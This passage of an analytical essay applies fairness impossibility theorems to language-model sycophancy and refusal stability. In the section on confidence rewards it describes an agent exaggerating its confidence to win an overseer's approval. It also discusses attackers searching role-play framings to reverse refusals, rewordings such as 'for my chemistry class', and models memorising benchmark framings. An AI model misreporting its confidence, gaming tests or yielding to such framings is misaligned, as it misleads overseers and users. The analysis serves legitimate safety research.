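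But such a model wastes information. In the earlier example, the correct probability of answer A was 0.31 if an expert had chosen B, 0.80 if a guesser had, and 0.63 for a model that couldn't distinguish the two. The last figure is calibrated over all users but wrong for both groups, so invariance to expertise has the same drawback as invariance to identity did for refusals.

Invariance to pressure avoids this conflict. With the question and the evidence fixed, a user's displeasure or repetition is not evidence about which answer is right, so the base rates are equal with and without pressure. If people who knew the answer insisted more than people who didn't, insistence would be evidence, and the conflict would reappear.

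The other exception, perfect prediction, also helps more with sycophancy than with refusal. If a model assigns a fact 99.9 percent probability and a user who is right 90 percent of the time disagrees, the model should still assign it 99.1 percent, so ignoring the user makes its estimate only slightly less accurate. More information about the world brings a model closer to perfect prediction on factual questions. It helps less with refusals, because two people with different intentions can send the same words.

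### Policies that everyone would reject

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* concerns a conflict between fairness and good outcomes. In its main example, a college can admit half of a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants. Everyone judging its admissions policy wants more graduates. They differ in how much they value diversity, but none opposes it.

The paper proves that for almost every population, any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness or a causal version of equalized odds is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that there is another feasible policy that every one of these people would prefer. In the simulated example, the only policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness is a lottery that admits everyone with probability one half, whatever their test scores. Other policies produce both more graduates and more diversity.

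In the example, race influences test scores, and an applicant of another race might have had any other score. The argument for the lottery starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires their chance to equal the average chance over all the scores they might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group must have the same chance. Repeating the argument from that group shows that everyone else has this chance too.

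The argument fails when each person has only one possible counterpart. If race changed every score by exactly five points, a college could satisfy counterfactual fairness without a lottery by setting cutoffs five points apart. Each prompt in a pair also has only one counterpart. The counterpart of "I think it's India. Which country grows the most rice?" is the same question without the opinion, never a different question, so an invariant model can still give every question its own answer. The lottery problem returns only if Z is the user's whole outlook, as it was for the café owner.

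The broader theorem has a different proof. An efficient policy sets one threshold for each group and accepts everyone whose expected value exceeds their group's threshold. Fairness usually imposes more conditions than there are thresholds to adjust, so an efficient policy can meet them all only by coincidence.

It matters little that a college has limited places while a chat assistant can answer one user without turning another away. The proof also covers a college with more places than applicants worth admitting, where the efficient policy is to admit everyone whose admission does more good than harm. Scarcity is necessary only if every applicant is worth admitting, since a college with enough room could then admit them all and treat everyone equally. Answering some requests does more harm than good, so the theorem can apply to a chat assistant without scarcity.

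It does apply to the request for attack code. Suppose answering a harmless user is worth 1 and answering a harmful one is worth −4. Answering a professional is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, and answering anyone else is worth 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. Under the efficient rule, the model answers only professionals. Under a rule that ignores identity, it can answer everyone, at an average loss of 0.5, or refuse everyone and gain nothing.

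A premise of the theorem about counterfactual and path-specific fairness fails when the cue is irrelevant. The theorem assumes that a case's value in the real world and its value in the counterfactual world have a joint density. Roughly, this means that points plotting one value against the other would spread over an area instead of lying on a line. If a user's insistence or a change of wording doesn't affect the value of answering, the two values are identical and every point lies on the diagonal. The efficient rule, which answers whenever answering is worthwhile, is then already invariant.

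The theorem also assumes that the people judging the policy agree on which decisions do more good than harm. This is reasonable for college admissions but doubtful for dual-use requests. A security researcher and a hospital administrator may disagree about whether a model should ever write attack code. An invariant rule may then have supporters even if the researcher thinks it gives up some value.

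### What a finite set of tests can establish

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair. Each of their criteria compares an average between two groups, such as the share of people a model approves. They represent the whole difference between the groups' data as a vector, δ, and each criterion as a direction, v. The groups satisfy a criterion when

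⟨v, δ⟩ = 0,

which means that the criterion's direction is perpendicular to the difference.

Suppose the groups satisfy every criterion on the list but still differ, so that δ is not zero. All the directions on the list are then perpendicular to δ. The direction of δ itself gives a new criterion, which the groups violate by an amount equal to the length of δ. This length is the maximum mean discrepancy that Veitch and colleagues used as a training penalty. Even with the new criterion added to the list, other pairs of groups can satisfy every criterion and still differ.

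For a language model, the two groups can be its decisions on clean prompts and its decisions on the same requests with a role-play framing. The overall refusal rates may match even though the framing makes the model refuse more medical questions and fewer legal ones. Checking each topic separately would catch this, but increases and decreases in refusals can also cancel out within medical questions.

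The theorem doesn't rule out an invariant model. If the framing has no effect, δ is zero and the model passes every possible test. The theorem assumes that the groups differ, but a tester of language models is trying to find out whether they do. It also counts every difference as unfair, while a change in tone under a role-play framing may be acceptable.

The theorem is about a list of statistics for one framing, but its reasoning extends to a test suite, which is usually a list of framings. Let s be the change in refusal probability as a function of the framing. Each test measures s at one framing, and s can be zero at any finite number of framings and large at others. This can happen when a model has memorized the framings in a public benchmark.

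More tests do help. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the best criteria are the directions in which the data varies most. They also show that, under standard assumptions, the largest difference that goes undetected with m of these criteria shrinks in proportion to m^(−αr), where α is how quickly the variation falls off from one direction to the next and r is how concentrated the difference between the groups is in the main directions. If α = 2 and r = ½, doubling the number of criteria halves the largest undetected difference. For refusal tests, this suggests using framings that differ as much as possible instead of many versions of the same role-play.

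Small tolerances can also add up. If each of 100 independent criteria may be off by 0.01, the total difference across them can reach √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. Any larger difference must lie partly outside these criteria.

A finite suite can also estimate how often a model fails, which is a weaker goal than certification. If a tester draws 300 framings at random from those that users actually write, and none of them changes the decision on a given request, the tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such framings would change it. This bound is of little use against an attacker, who doesn't choose framings at random. The result on shrinking differences is similarly weak, because an attacker can look for the rare directions that its assumptions make unimportant.

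### One model for every task

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a general-purpose language model can't satisfy any of the standard definitions of fairness. Their argument is about feasibility and is not a theorem, and they acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically. The parts that bear on invariance concern context, causal structure and composition.

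Which attributes a model should ignore depends on the context. A lender's model should ignore gender, but a medical model may need it, and so may a model editing an email about a conflict where gender matters. Removing the information for one task makes the model worse at the others. Whether a user's opinion should matter also depends on the task. A user's view that a poem is too sad shouldn't affect whether the model attributes it to Keats, but it should affect which poem the model recommends for a wedding. So no single list of forbidden influences can cover every use of a model. Still, the rule that pressure shouldn't change a factual answer needs less adjustment between tasks than most fairness criteria, because a fact is the same in every context. Rules about refusal need more adjustment, because the likely use of an answer depends on where the developer has deployed the model.

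Anthis and colleagues also argue that counterfactual fairness would require knowing the causal structure of every task. They criticize studies that only edit the prompt, for example by rewriting it in African American English, because a person from another group would differ in more than writing style. This objection matters less for tests of pressure, which hold the rest of the message fixed on purpose.

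Two fair models can form an unfair system when combined. Suppose a chat assistant and a separate safety classifier each block 10 percent of the requests in each of two groups. If they block the same requests in one group and different requests in the other, the combined system blocks 10 percent in the first group and 20 percent in the second.

Exact invariance doesn't have this problem. If neither the assistant nor the classifier changes its decision when the wording changes, the combined decision can't change either. Approximate invariance does weaken, since two parts that each change 5 percent of their decisions can together change up to 10 percent. The combined decision may also change if the first part passes on text instead of a decision, because two summaries with the same meaning may differ in wording, and the second part may respond to the difference.

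Some topics are also harder for a general-purpose model to judge than others. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that if no rule can get the error rate on one group below some level, any rule with equal error rates across groups has at least that much error overall. Suppose a model can't avoid getting 15 percent of cybersecurity requests wrong, because the users' intentions are hidden, but could get only 1 percent of cooking requests wrong. Equal error rates would require it to get at least 15 percent of cooking requests wrong too. Neither sycophancy resistance nor refusal stability requires this, because both compare versions of one request rather than error rates across topics.

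Than also claims that learning from finite data makes disparity unavoidable, even when a perfect rule exists, but the theorem presented for this doesn't rule out equal treatment. The proof shows that in the worst case, the ratio of the error rates outside and inside a group averages at least 1/4, and equal error rates satisfy this bound because their ratio is 1. It is still plausible that models learn rare cases less accurately, which suggests that refusals may be least stable for unusual dialects and phrasings.

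### Rewards for sounding confident

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an AI agent that states its confidence before it acts. In the simplest case, an overseer approves the action if the stated confidence, r, reaches a threshold, t. Apart from a term that r doesn't affect, the agent's expected reward is

−w_C(r − p)² + w_A R · 1[r ≥ t],

where p is the true probability of success, R is the value of the task, w_C is the weight on calibration, and w_A is the weight on acting autonomously. Without the second term, the best report is the honest one, r = p.

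Suppose t is 0.8, p is 0.6, and w_C and R are both 1. An honest report of 0.6 doesn't get approval and scores 0. A report of 0.8 loses 0.04 in calibration and gains w_A, so the agent scores higher by exaggerating if w_A is more than 0.04. If w_A is 0.1, the agent exaggerates whenever p is between about 0.48 and 0.8.

Lovén and colleagues prove that if some tasks are beyond such an agent's reliable competence, it can have any two of these properties, but not all three: always choosing the best action (helpfulness), reporting its confidence accurately (calibration) and acting without permission. They call an agent that gives up calibration an "autonomous-sycophant" and one that gives up helpfulness a "conservative-refusal" agent. Their experiment with 540 configurations supported all five hypotheses they tested.

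The sycophant and refuser in this theorem are less closely related to sycophancy and refusal in language models than their names suggest. The sycophant exaggerates its own confidence and need not agree with anyone's opinion, and the refuser avoids tasks it might fail, whether or not they are harmful. The theorem also assumes that an overseer relies on the agent's own report and that the agent is rewarded for acting autonomously. Usually, neither condition holds for a chat assistant that answers questions.

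The underlying mechanism does apply to sycophancy, though. Suppose a model estimates that a user's claim has probability p of being right but reports r, and its reward is −(r − p)² + wr, where the second term represents the user's pleasure at hearing agreement. The best report is then p + w/2. With w = 0.2, the model overstates the probability by 10 percentage points. This explains how preference training can produce sycophancy, but it isn't an impossibility result, because answering questions doesn't require the second term. If a developer removes it, the model maximizes its reward by reporting p.

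For refusals, the premises could hold if a model had to report a request's risk before getting permission to carry it out, and training also rewarded completing tasks. This would create an incentive to understate the risk. Lovén and colleagues describe two solutions, commitment and role separation, which preserve helpfulness and calibration but give up full autonomy.

### Approximate fairness

Most of these theorems concern exact equality, so one response is to accept small differences. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, cite Bell and colleagues, who found many models across 18 real datasets that nearly satisfied criteria that conflict in theory. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that as the permitted differences shrink to zero, the data must approach equal base rates or perfect prediction.

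Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show how much unfairness remains for a score that is calibrated over the population as a whole:

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × [P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0)].

Here G = 1 marks one of the two groups and Y = 1 marks a harmful request. Miscalibration is a weighted sum, over all scores, of the difference between the groups' shares of harmful requests at each score. Imbalance is a weighted sum, over both values of Y, of the difference between the groups' average scores among requests with that value. A score or value of Y gets more weight if it is common and if both groups are well represented there.

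In the attack-code example, users who aren't professionals send 83 percent of the harmful requests and 36 percent of the harmless ones, so the term in brackets is 0.476. The two possible scores compare as follows.

| Estimated probability of harm | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for everyone | 0.21 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 10% for professionals, 50% for others | 0.17 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |

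Ignoring identity eliminates the imbalance but increases the total, because it makes the score less accurate. More information about intent would reduce the total, and perfect information would reduce it to zero. Verifying accounts may therefore ease the conflict more than any adjustment to the model's scores would.

Dai and Xiao argue that developers should keep conflicting metrics, partly because each represents a different view of fairness and partly because optimizing for several makes it harder for a model to exploit any one of them. The second reason fits findings on sycophancy, where models trained only to resist pressure often stopped updating on evidence. But resisting pressure and updating on evidence don't conflict in theory, so developers should be less willing to accept a trade-off between them than between calibration and equal error rates.

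Approximate invariance is still weak protection against an attacker. If 2 percent of framings reversed a refusal, an attacker who tried 50 random framings would have a 64 percent chance of reversing it.

### Changing behavior, and separating scores from decisions

Base rates may change if people respond to how a system treats them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, construct a system that first equalizes error rates between groups by randomizing some decisions. It then adjusts the penalties and rewards attached to the decisions until both groups behave alike, which makes their base rates equal. Error rates and PPVs can then both be equal across groups, but the same decision may have harsher consequences for one group than for the other.

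A company could try this with refusals by suspending accounts that send harmful requests. If suspensions reduced the harmful share in group 1 from 50 to 10 percent, the identity would give both groups a wrongful refusal rate of 2.2 percent. But many people who mean harm would probably change their wording instead of their intentions, for example by adding "for my chemistry class". Penn and Patty point out that this kind of response leaves the base rates unchanged, so the original conflict remains. The remedy seems even less useful for sycophancy, since penalizing users is unlikely to make them right more often.

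The randomization in the first step is a bigger problem for refusal stability. In the example with three kinds of text, the model could raise group 2's wrongful refusal rate to 20 percent by refusing 160 of its 800 harmless plain requests at random. Error rates would then be equal in the two groups, but two identical plain requests would get different decisions 32 percent of the time, which is the instability the developer wanted to avoid.

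Another reply is to apply different criteria at different stages. Penn and Patty describe a result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who show that under certain conditions a system can have calibrated scores and still make decisions with equal error rates. The criteria no longer conflict because one applies to the scores and the other to the decisions.

The same separation of estimates from decisions is useful for invariance. A model could estimate a 10 percent risk for professionals and a 50 percent risk for others, and still give both the same limited answer, such as an explanation of the vulnerability without working code. Its estimates would be calibrated and its decisions invariant. Professionals would still lose access to the code, but the developer could see that loss and decide whether to accept it. For sycophancy, a model can consider a user's expertise when estimating which answer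 is right, while keeping its tone and willingness to disagree the same for every user.

### Verdicts

| Result | What it needs | Sycophancy resistance | Refusal stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues; Chouldechova | Different base rates and imperfect prediction | No conflict with ignoring pressure. Ignoring expertise costs calibration. | No conflict when the likely use is the same. Ignoring an identity that predicts harm costs calibration. |
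| *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* | A factor that changes the value of a decision, and agreement on which decisions are worthwhile. Scarcity is not essential. | Does not apply to pressure. Applies to expertise. | Does not apply to mere rewording. Can apply to identity, except where people disagree about which requests to grant. |
| Matsui Smola and Smola | A finite list of criteria and a real difference between the groups | Limits what tests can prove, but an invariant model remains possible. | The same, and more serious because attackers search for untested framings. |
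| Anthis and colleagues | Many contexts with different requirements. An informal argument. | Weak for facts, stronger for advice and matters of taste. | Strong, because the likely use depends on context. |
| Lovén and colleagues | Approval that depends on reported confidence, a reward for autonomy, and tasks beyond the agent's competence | The theorem does not apply to ordinary answers, but a reward for agreement distorts them in a similar way. | Applies only if the model's own report of risk helps it get permission. |
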